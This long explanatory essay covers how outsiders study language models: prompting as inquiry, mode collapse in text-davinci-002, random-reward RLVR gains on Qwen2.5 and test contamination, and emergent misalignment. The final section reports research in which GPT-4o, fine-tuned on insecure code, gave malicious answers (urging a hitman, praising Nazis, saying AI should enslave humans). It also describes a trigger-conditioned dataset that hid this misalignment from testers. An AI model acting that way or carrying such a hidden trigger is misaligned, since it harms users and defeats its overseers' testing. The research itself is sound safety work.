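The picture helps predict what a base model will do. For example, it suggests that the model will answer a medical question differently in text that looks like a hospital's website than in text that looks like a forum for teenagers, and that it makes little sense to ask which answer the model "believes". It also suggests why step-by-step prompting works. People who write "let's think step by step" usually go on to reason, and text that contains reasoning more often reaches the right answer.

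### The case for prompting as a science

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) distinguish prompt engineering from prompt science. Prompt engineers look for the wording that gives the best score on one task with one model. Prompt scientists vary the wording to find a regularity, state it as a falsifiable claim, and test it. One such claim is that adding "let's think step by step" raises scores in mathematics. Many machine-learning researchers look down on prompting as fiddling, which Holtzman and Tan think confuses the two activities.

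Their best example is GPT-4. Early users reported impressive new abilities, and later researchers used carefully varied prompts to find the limits of some of them. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding one. It did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. So the researchers learned something about the training data without seeing it. They could also have predicted GPT-4's score on a shift of 9 fairly well.

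Critics object that tiny changes in a prompt can alter the result. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity, though a nuisance to engineers, helps scientists find out what the model responds to. Critics also object that findings about one model will not hold for another. Holtzman and Tan reply that researchers can check, and that step-by-step reasoning has held up across families of large models. They add that a language model is in some ways a better subject than a person, since researchers can run the same experiment on it many times with one detail changed.

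Holtzman and Tan go further and claim that prompting first revealed nearly every major capability of language models. Their list includes learning from a few examples in the prompt, chain-of-thought reasoning, and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the revisions. But the leading work on these came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respectively, where the people doing the prompting had trained the models or were close colleagues of those who had. This history is good evidence that prompting is productive, but much weaker evidence that it is equally productive for someone with only an API key.

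Step-by-step prompting did at least point towards a change in training, since developers later trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to work through problems in steps. An outsider in 2022 could reasonably have guessed that such training would improve models. Kojima and colleagues did not predict this, though, and urged researchers to explore what prompts could already bring out before preparing data for further training.

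### A model that kept giving the same answer

In November 2022 janus, who had been working at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", to the effect that there is no one answer to this question. The probabilities displayed by the API showed that the model had put more than 99% on a single choice for most tokens in the reply. The base model, davinci, spread its probability over many different replies. Janus called the phenomenon mode collapse, a term borrowed from work on image generators.

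In a cleaner test, Janus asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100, started the answer with "Ok, the integer is", and read off the probabilities for what came next. Davinci's were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42. Text-davinci-002 had a much higher peak at 97. With other wordings, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from about 10% to about 70%. When the prompt described a fair die, the model put most weight on the highest number. The distribution became fairly flat only when the prompt imitated a Python session.

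Some people suggested that the model was simply running at too low a temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token. At temperature T, each probability pᵢ becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

so a value above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Janus found that 1.4 changed little, while 1.9 soon produced word salad. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the favourite token has a probability of about 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.01%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.9 the nonsense takes about 87% and the favourite 12%, while the sensible alternative rises only to 0.1%. Turning up the temperature cannot restore the variety of the base model if training has pushed the reasonable alternatives down almost as far as the absurd ones.

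The replies were also hard to change. Janus rewrote part of the answer about bugs to say that some people believe in them because they mistake shadows for substance, then let the model continue. The continuation explained the remark and ended with exactly the same sentence as before.

People outside OpenAI made all these observations using only the API. A reader of *Mysteries of mode collapse* could have predicted text-davinci-002's replies to many new questions better than someone who knew only how base models behave.

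### The wrong cause

The post's original title added "due to RLHF". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers from a model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

There were good reasons to suspect this method. Pretraining penalises a model for being more confident than the evidence justifies. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in penalty, and if one answer scores best, giving it every time can raise the model's score. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, also told janus about a model that he and his colleagues had accidentally trained too hard to produce cheerful text, so that every story it began ended up at a wedding party.

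Janus had first considered that the fine-tuning data might contain many tactful answers to controversial questions, and that the model had learned to treat a question about bugs as controversial. The model's stories seemed to rule this out. Janus had asked for a humorous story, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer whose client was LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one engineer had declared sentient. In version after version, the narrator walked out almost at once. The fine-tuning data can't have contained many such stories, so janus concluded that the training method itself must cause the collapse.

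But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. On 19 November 2022 janus published a correction, having heard this from several credible sources. Soon afterwards OpenAI released an index of its models for researchers, which listed the method as "FeedME". Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* used the index to explain how text-davinci-002 differed from its successor, text-davinci-003. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, training it to imitate answers written by people and answers from other models that people had rated seven out of seven. Of the two, only text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF.

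The mistake was easy to make. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the "InstructGPT" models were now the default on its API, and the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF. A side note in the announcement said the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. Over several months, Janus talked to dozens of people about the strange effects of RLHF on this model. Nobody objected, including people who presumably knew how it was trained, and Janus took their silence as confirmation.

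The comparison was also flawed because text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on a great deal of computer code, rather than on davinci. Janus suspected this and mentioned in a footnote that code-davinci-002 gave random numbers much like davinci's, which makes the flaw less serious. Most users did not know that the base model had changed, because OpenAI had not publicly used the name GPT-3.5 before the index appeared.

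The index also affected other research. When Kojima and colleagues plotted scores against model size, three of their four instruction-following models came from the older GPT-3 series, and the fourth and largest was text-davinci-002. A jump at the top of that curve could reflect the extra size or the training on code. They had also argued that text-davinci-002 was not specially prepared for multi-step reasoning, citing the data described in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI said it had reused that paper's feedback data, but the paper did not describe the newer base model on which text-davinci-002 was built. Their main result still holds because they found similar gains with the original GPT-3 and with PaLM.

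### A follow-up test

With the index published, outsiders could make a fairer comparison. In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture did so with a base model, text-davinci-002 (FeedME) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). They measured how spread out each model's next-token probabilities were, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when the model is certain of one token and about 4.6 when it divides its probability evenly among the numbers from 0 to 100. They had to estimate part of it, because the API returned probabilities for only some of the tokens.

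On the prompt that had produced 97, text-davinci-002 collapsed again but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, two of them new, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The lawyer's story held up worst, because the original davinci, run at a low temperature of 0.3, also had somebody leave in six of ten attempts and got stuck repeating itself in three of the others. Fine-tuning may therefore not have caused the story that persuaded janus to look beyond the fine-tuning data.

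The Conjecture team suggested why RLHF might even protect against collapse. Developers usually train the model to maximise

reward − β · Σ p log(p / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to an output, p is the probability the model gives it now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that abandons the variety it started with therefore pays for it. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such term. The team did not show that the penalty was large enough in practice to make the difference.

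Commenters first objected that the test had used davinci as the base model throughout. The team reran the main comparison with code-davinci-002, and the results did not change much. A more serious objection was that per-token entropy may be the wrong measure. A chess grandmaster facing a weak player may have several equally good moves at every turn, all leading to a win. Similarly, a model could vary its wording freely and still end every story with a wedding. One commenter found text-davinci-003 far worse than text-davinci-002 at poetry, because it kept returning to the same sentimental verse whatever the instructions. The team had tried to measure similarity of meaning with another OpenAI model, but gave up because it rated near-identical texts as far apart.

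RLHF might still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI, asked where the highly rated answers for FeedME had come from, said they were from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits.

Text-davinci-002 did put nearly all its probability on a few stock answers, and the second team saw this too. But the claim that RLHF had caused it did not hold up, so there was no longer a basis for confidently predicting that a model trained with RLHF would do the same. A more ordinary explanation, that the model was copying a pattern in its fine-tuning data, now seems to match what OpenAI did more closely, although nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

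Much of what outsiders lacked here was withheld information rather than tacit knowledge, and OpenAI could have supplied it in one sentence. But outsiders also had no way to correct themselves by experiment. Because nobody outside could tell what the GPT-3 models had learned from, one commenter proposed training several models on known data with different methods. OpenAI's fine-tuning service would have allowed a rough version of this on davinci, at least for the supervised method. Users who only sent prompts could keep collecting examples of collapse, but each would have fitted the wrong explanation and the right one equally well.

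### Three days' notice for Codex

On Monday 20 March 2023, the day the Conjecture test appeared, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex models that Thursday. They included code-davinci-002, the base model needed for a fair comparison.

OpenAI opened Codex to selected users in August 2021 as a tool for turning plain English into computer code (OpenAI, 2021). Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people also used it for many other purposes, partly because OpenAI had charged nothing for it during more than a year of testing. Some researchers also considered it the best model in the GPT-3 line at learning from examples in a prompt.

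AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts. The count misses papers published elsewhere and papers that used the model without naming it in the abstract, though it presumably includes a few that only discussed it. The article's figure of "hundreds" of papers that nobody could now reproduce is an extrapolation. Jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on how successive prompting methods had raised scores on GSM8K, complained on Twitter that all the papers in that area over the past year had relied on code-davinci-002. This was an exaggeration, since Kojima and colleagues had mainly used text-davinci-002, but the problem was real, because researchers have to try two prompts on the same model to tell which is better. Jkronand thought text-davinci-003 was probably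 a close replacement but had not tested it thoroughly because it cost money.

OpenAI partly gave way within days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, the company promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, and one message on Twitter explained, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI decided who qualified. AI Snake Oil objected that the company did not explain its criteria and offered access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI did keep the model running, however. Its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, more than two months after the shutdown date.

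OpenAI also announced that davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would become unavailable on 4 January 2024, so nobody can now settle the argument about mode collapse by rerunning the prompts. Requests for "davinci" would go automatically to a newer model, davinci-002, so a researcher who ran an old script after that date would have received an answer from a different model, perhaps without noticing.

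### Whether closed models can be objects of research

Michaelov and colleagues have since made a general case against closed models, because their versions change, they have hidden components, and they return only text. They conclude that researchers could in principle evaluate or compare such models reliably, but only if providers fixed these problems.

Michaelov and colleagues think providers could help by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving credible assurances that they have done so. They know of no provider that does all this. They want researchers to use open weights where they can and to justify any exception, and they would allow reviewers to reject papers that don't. They don't accept a closed model's better scores as a sufficient excuse, because those scores have the same problems.

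The GPT-3 API avoided some of these difficulties while it lasted, but janus still got the cause wrong. Open weights would not have revealed the cause either, because a finished model's weights do not show what method produced them. Researchers have since drawn wrong causal conclusions from open-weight models.

Holtzman and Tan would reply that behaviour is worth studying even when its cause is unknown. Psychologists learned much about memory and perception without observing the brain directly, and neuroscientists later built on their results. Step-by-step prompting supports this argument. Kojima and colleagues studied it mostly on a closed model whose origins they partly misunderstood, but it also worked on other models. A strict reviewer might have rejected the paper in 2022 because of its curve of scores against model size, which was right to doubt, but that would have meant rejecting the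 main result too.

The comparison with psychology works best for findings that hold across many models. Psychologists can repeat an experiment on new people because people change little from one decade to the next. Someone who has studied only text-davinci-002 is more like a psychologist with a single patient, and someone else can replace that patient overnight. Holtzman and Tan say that claims from prompting are easiest to test on open-weight models.

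They also compare prompting to plant breeding, since breeders learned to produce the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genes. But breeders chose which plants to cross and saw what grew, so they could learn how changing the parents changed the offspring. Users of the GPT-3 API saw only the models that OpenAI had decided to sell access to, and most of them were mistaken about how text-davinci-002 had been trained.

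## Qwen's open weights and the random-reward result of 2025

Users of the GPT-3 API could do little to test their explanation of mode collapse, whereas people who download open weights can test their explanations by training the model further. In 2025 many researchers further trained Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and several reported that surprisingly weak training signals made the models much better at mathematics. One team then trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score rose about three-quarters as much as with correct feedback.

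### Rewards that a program can check

All these experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces RLHF's reward model with a program that compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This works well for mathematics, where most problems have one right answer, and it played a large part in training reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

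Academic groups mostly run RLVR with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, 16 in most of the experiments below.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r.
3. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group and calculates an "advantage", A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
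4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

GRPO usually makes several small adjustments from one batch of answers, and it limits how far they can go. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answers. For each token, GRPO tries to increase

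min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" means that any ρ outside the range counts as the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely, GRPO stops pushing it up, and once a penalised token has become 20% less likely, GRPO stops pushing it down. Clipping therefore keeps one unusual batch from changing the model too much.

### Why so many groups used Qwen

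Qwen2.5 was free to download, came in versions small enough for university hardware, and did well on mathematics for its size. A typical RLVR run on the seven-billion-parameter version took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. This was twice as many GPUs as a typical academic could use at one time, but the run needed far less compute than pretraining.

Qwen's popularity also led more researchers to use it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) say they started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics, partly because earlier papers had used it. Sharing a starting model makes results easier to compare, but researchers can then mistake a peculiarity of that model for a general fact about reinforcement learning, because they don't see the method fail on other models.

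### Training on coin tosses

Shao and colleagues tested how little information a reward could carry and still improve the model. They replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes, keeping everything else the same. They called some of these substitutes "spurious" because they had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. They measured performance on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 advanced math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of them before the extra training.

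| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The commonest of 64 answers that the original model had given | 27.1 |
| One example | The right answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

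These figures come from the paper's first version, of June 2025. The figures for correct and random rewards are the same in the revised version of February 2026.

Random rewards raised the score even when they were rare. When only one answer in a thousand received a reward, about 98% of the groups of 16 answers contained no reward and so had no effect on the model, yet the score still rose by roughly 15 to 20 points, though it took longer. With no rewards at all, the model did not change.

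Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct rewards.

The team also retested two published methods that needed almost no correct answers, one based on majority votes and the other on a single example. Both worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did little for the other families. Anyone who predicted from the original papers that these methods would improve Llama would mostly have been wrong. The researchers who developed the methods had full access to the weights and had run real training experiments, but nearly all their practice was with one model family.

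### Python without a computer

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math did and the other models didn't. They found that 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it couldn't run code. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

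Shao and colleagues called this habit "code reasoning". Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it about 28%. (The first version of the paper also gives 29% and 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Averaged across the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

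This correlation could be a coincidence, so the team also changed the amount of code directly by making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." With no training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

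The team then withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The format reward stopped helping, as they had expected. But the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues presented the code explanation as a case study and suggested that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

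### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

Rewards assigned by coin toss don't depend on the answer, so without clipping, their average effect on each token's probability is zero. This is true even when most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalised answers are then correct too, and the two effects cancel out.

Shao and colleagues argued that clipping upsets this balance. If a token has become more than 20% more likely since the model wrote the answers, GRPO ignores the lucky answers that contain it, but the unlucky ones still lower its probability. If the token has become more than 20% less likely, GRPO ignores the unlucky answers, and the lucky ones raise its probability. Clipping therefore moves the token's probability back towards the permitted range in both cases.

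For a token that was already very likely, however, the range has no upper end that matters. If it starts with a probability of 0.85 and ε is 0.2, the limits are

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02

No probability can be greater than 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit. Clipping will pull it up if it falls below 0.68 but will never pull it down. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross either. Over many rounds, the model should do more of what it already did most often. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing Python, which helps it. Llama has no equally useful habit for the same bias to strengthen.

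To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off. The model's average confidence in its tokens, which had risen with clipping, now stayed about the same, and random rewards no longer reliably improved its scores. A few unclipped runs still reached high scores, apparently by luck, and they left the exact mechanism to future work.

### Finishing the question before answering it

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the rise in Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score might only mean that the model had become better at recalling answers it had seen in training. Alibaba had trained it on an enormous quantity of web text, which may have included MATH-500, since many websites publish well-known test problems with their solutions. The presence of test problems in training data is called contamination.

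Wu and colleagues could not inspect Alibaba's data, so they looked for traces of it in the model. They gave it the first part of each problem and checked whether it produced the rest word for word. For example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", which nobody could have worked out from the first half, and then gave the right answer, 7.

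Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set published after Qwen2.5. It completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 edition.

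The team then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions at random, so the model could not have seen the problems before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Since many of the answers were long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, the correct reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

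where a is the model's answer and b the right one (the team added a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero). An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 would earn about 0.75.

With this reward the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. When the team rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

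The word-completion test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that this exposure explains the effect of random rewards, because it changed several things at once. Long sums are a different kind of task from competition problems, and a habit of writing Python may not help with them if the model can't run the code. The correct reward also gave partial credit, while the random one was still all or nothing.

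### How far the two explanations conflict

Both teams accepted the clipping argument in 2025, and Wu and colleagues used the same example of a token at 0.85. But Shao and colleagues thought clipping makes a way of solving problems more likely, while Wu and colleagues thought it makes remembered answers more likely. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, which gives limits of 0.4 and 0.6. The token's probability can reach both limits, so there is no likely answer for clipping to favour.

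Each side has a result that the other has trouble explaining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling the old answers. But their random reward raised its score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while on AIME 2025 every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The two editions should be about equally hard, but only the older one could have been in the training data. Each has 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

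The explanations may also overlap. Some of Qwen's solutions to incomplete problems contained valid Python code, and Shao and colleagues had guessed that Qwen's pretraining data included many mathematical solutions with code. Qwen may have learned both the habit of writing code and the answers from the same web pages.

Part of the gain may not have needed training. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the first team reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, made the Qwen base models perform much worse. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning restored performance the model already had without the template. It would have helped to know how well the model could do without random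 rewards before studying their effect.

### What later studies found

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their experiments the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported. They also cited work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not consistently help.

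Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family too. Without clipping, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though its training broke down around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount. The smallest Qwen2.5-Math model did not improve, even though it may well have seen the same test problems as the larger one, so contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. But Chen and colleagues say that both models behind the distilled Llama also showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so contamination may still be part of the cause.

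They proposed that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem are correct. The "damage" is the part of the useful training signal that random rewards destroy, and on average it equals

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, n(G − n)/G is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, which helps explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less. But the formula also gives exactly the amount of signal that correct rewards would have provided, and random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the model's ability. The formula therefore doesn't show where an improvement would come from.

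*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the effect to particular layers and concluded that training had switched the model from reasoning to recall. But it counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve the problem would show the same pattern, so this result is weaker evidence for contamination than it seems.

The most informative later study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used OLMo-2, a model whose training is public. It applied random rewards to checkpoints from different stages of training and tested them on newly generated word problems. Neither correct nor random rewards helped checkpoints from early pretraining much. Correct rewards worked on checkpoints from later in pretraining, but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards produced large gains only on checkpoints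 from "mid-training", when the developers had switched from mostly web text to a selected mixture with more material aimed at particular tasks.

Mao and colleagues also compared the last checkpoint before this switch with one from shortly after it. They trained each one 16 times, using the same answers and random rewards for both. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, its best run ended at 9.5%, while the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

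The later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average in that experiment, and nearly all of that came from the best of the 16 runs. A researcher who had done only one run would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing to OLMo-2, much as Shao and colleagues had concluded for the finished model.

The problems were new, so leaked answers can't fully explain the result. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Some runs still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems, while no run without the instruction got above 23%. The model had no actual questions to learn from, so it seems to have been learning a way of responding to mathematical questions.

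They also compared two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A researcher who knew only the starting scores would have had no reason to expect such different results.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It adds that almost any reward can look useful if the test is older than the model.

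### Who could have settled it, and who found the error

With open weights, outsiders could guess what a change in post-training would do and test the guess in about a day. Most people would have guessed that random rewards do nothing, and they would have been wrong about this model. But explaining the result required knowing what was in Qwen's pretraining data, which the weights don't list. Researchers could only infer it from how the model completed half-finished problems and from the output it made up for Python code that was never run.

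Alibaba could presumably search its training data for the MATH-500 problems. Chen and colleagues had a co-author at DAMO, an Alibaba research organisation, yet their paper relied on Wu and colleagues for evidence of contamination. Even with the search results, measuring how much the leaked problems or the Python solutions mattered would require another pretraining run without them. OLMo's checkpoints helped Mao and colleagues find when the change happened, but not which documents caused it.

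Still, outsiders discovered without Alibaba's help that the earlier results did not generalise. They ran the same experiment on several model families, which API users could not do with competing companies' models unless each company offered the same kind of training. In its summary for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, *Spurious Rewards* recommends this as normal practice and suggests including a spurious reward as a control. If a new method does no better than random rewards, it probably accounts for little of the gain.

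This is good advice, but testing five rewards on ten models takes 50 runs, or about 50 days on a single machine with eight A100s. Groups with less equipment will be tempted to use one popular model again.

*Spurious Rewards* shares four authors with the technical report on OLMo 2: Nathan Lambert, Pang Wei Koh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Luke Zettlemoyer. They had no part in making Qwen, but they were not typical outsiders, because their team had pretrained a language model of its own. Nobody can say whether that experience made them more suspicious of the Qwen results. Wu and colleagues, however, found the leaked problems using only the finished weights and the first halves of old exam questions.

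## Fine-tuning through an API: how narrow training produced broad misbehaviour

In late 2024 an outside group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, on a small dataset of faulty code. The group found that this training made the model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Owain Evans, who runs the Berkeley non-profit Truthful AI, supervised the work, and OpenAI contributed computing credits.

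### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help and receives only code with a security flaw, without any warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer alter the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of similar tasks, as the group had expected.

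The group then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person should do. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman or taking expired medicine, praised Nazis, or declared that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning here that they conflicted with human values, compared with 0% from the original GPT-4o. The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

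An unmodified GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100. The group did not simply take the grade that the judge wrote, but calculated a weighted average

score = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k)

where k is a possible grade and p(k) is the probability that the judge gave to it. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and the group discarded any that a similar test rated as incoherent. This method needs an API that returns log-probabilities, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o.

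The group had picked the eight questions because they brought out the effect. Evans told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that the rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. He added that even a thoroughly malicious model need not reach 100%, since it could answer a question about dinner guests politely. He also said the group had found the misalignment by accident while studying whether fine-tuned models could describe their own behaviour.

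### What the controls ruled out

The group changed the training data in several ways to find out what caused the effect.

| Training data | Result | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The same requests, answered with secure code | Misalignment of 1 or 2% at most | Any narrow training on code has this effect |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for a security class | Most of the misalignment disappeared | The flawed code is enough by itself |
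| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Few misaligned answers to ordinary questions | The training merely removed the model's safeguards |

The model trained on insecure code also refused most openly harmful requests, unlike a "jailbroken" model. Betley and colleagues concluded that the broad misbehaviour depended on the intent implied by the training examples. Someone who slips a flaw into a beginner's program without mentioning it is probably malicious, while someone who supplies the same flaw to a teacher is being helpful.

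Two further datasets complicated this account. One contained insecure code only where the request included a trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and ordinary ones otherwise, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem. The other consisted of 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had written under instructions to be "evil and misaligned". The group removed the instructions and trained a fresh copy on the numbers, which often included 666 and 911. Although the numbers themselves were harmless, this model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data.

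Format mattered for the insecure-code models too. They gave more misaligned answers when the question required a reply in the form of Python code.

Evans's explanation resembles janus's picture of base models as simulators. Training has to make insecure code more likely, and one way to do that is to give more weight to a malicious version of the assistant. With only two characters,

p(insecure code) = w · p(insecure code | malicious) + (1 − w) · p(insecure code | helpful)

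where w is the weight on the malicious one. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the malicious character writes insecure code 90% of the time and the helpful one 1%. Reaching 80% then requires a w of about 0.89. If that weight applied everywhere, the malicious character would answer nearly nine in ten ordinary questions, far more than the observed 20% suggests. Evans thinks the coding requests look so unlike normal conversation that the usual assistant mostly survives outside them. This fits the results on format. It explains the direction of the change, but Evans admits that nobody knows why the percentages come out as they do.

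### The survey

Before announcing the result, the group surveyed AI researchers and AI safety researchers to see whether they could predict it. The respondents did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the survey as pre-registered, meaning that the group recorded its plan in advance. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said the group had not told respondents that it already had a surprising finding. This was a sensible precaution, because people who know an experiment's outcome tend to think they would have guessed it.

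Evans called it "a little survey", and he did not give the number of respondents or the spread of their answers in either interview. It therefore supports the claim that the result surprised specialists in general, but it cannot show whether people who train frontier models did any better than people who only use them, which is the comparison that matters most here.

Other evidence suggests that the owners had no special foresight. Researchers at OpenAI later called the effect surprising and credited Evans's group with discovering it. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the group's knowledge, nobody had predicted such behaviour. Some people had long expected training to generalise in strange ways, but almost any strange result would have fitted that expectation.

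Experience with the API may even have misled Evans. In an online discussion, he agreed that nothing in 6,000 coding examples would stop bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. He would still have expected the model to behave normally on those subjects, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's API usually left a model's other abilities intact. That pattern, though real, did not extend from abilities to the assistant's character.

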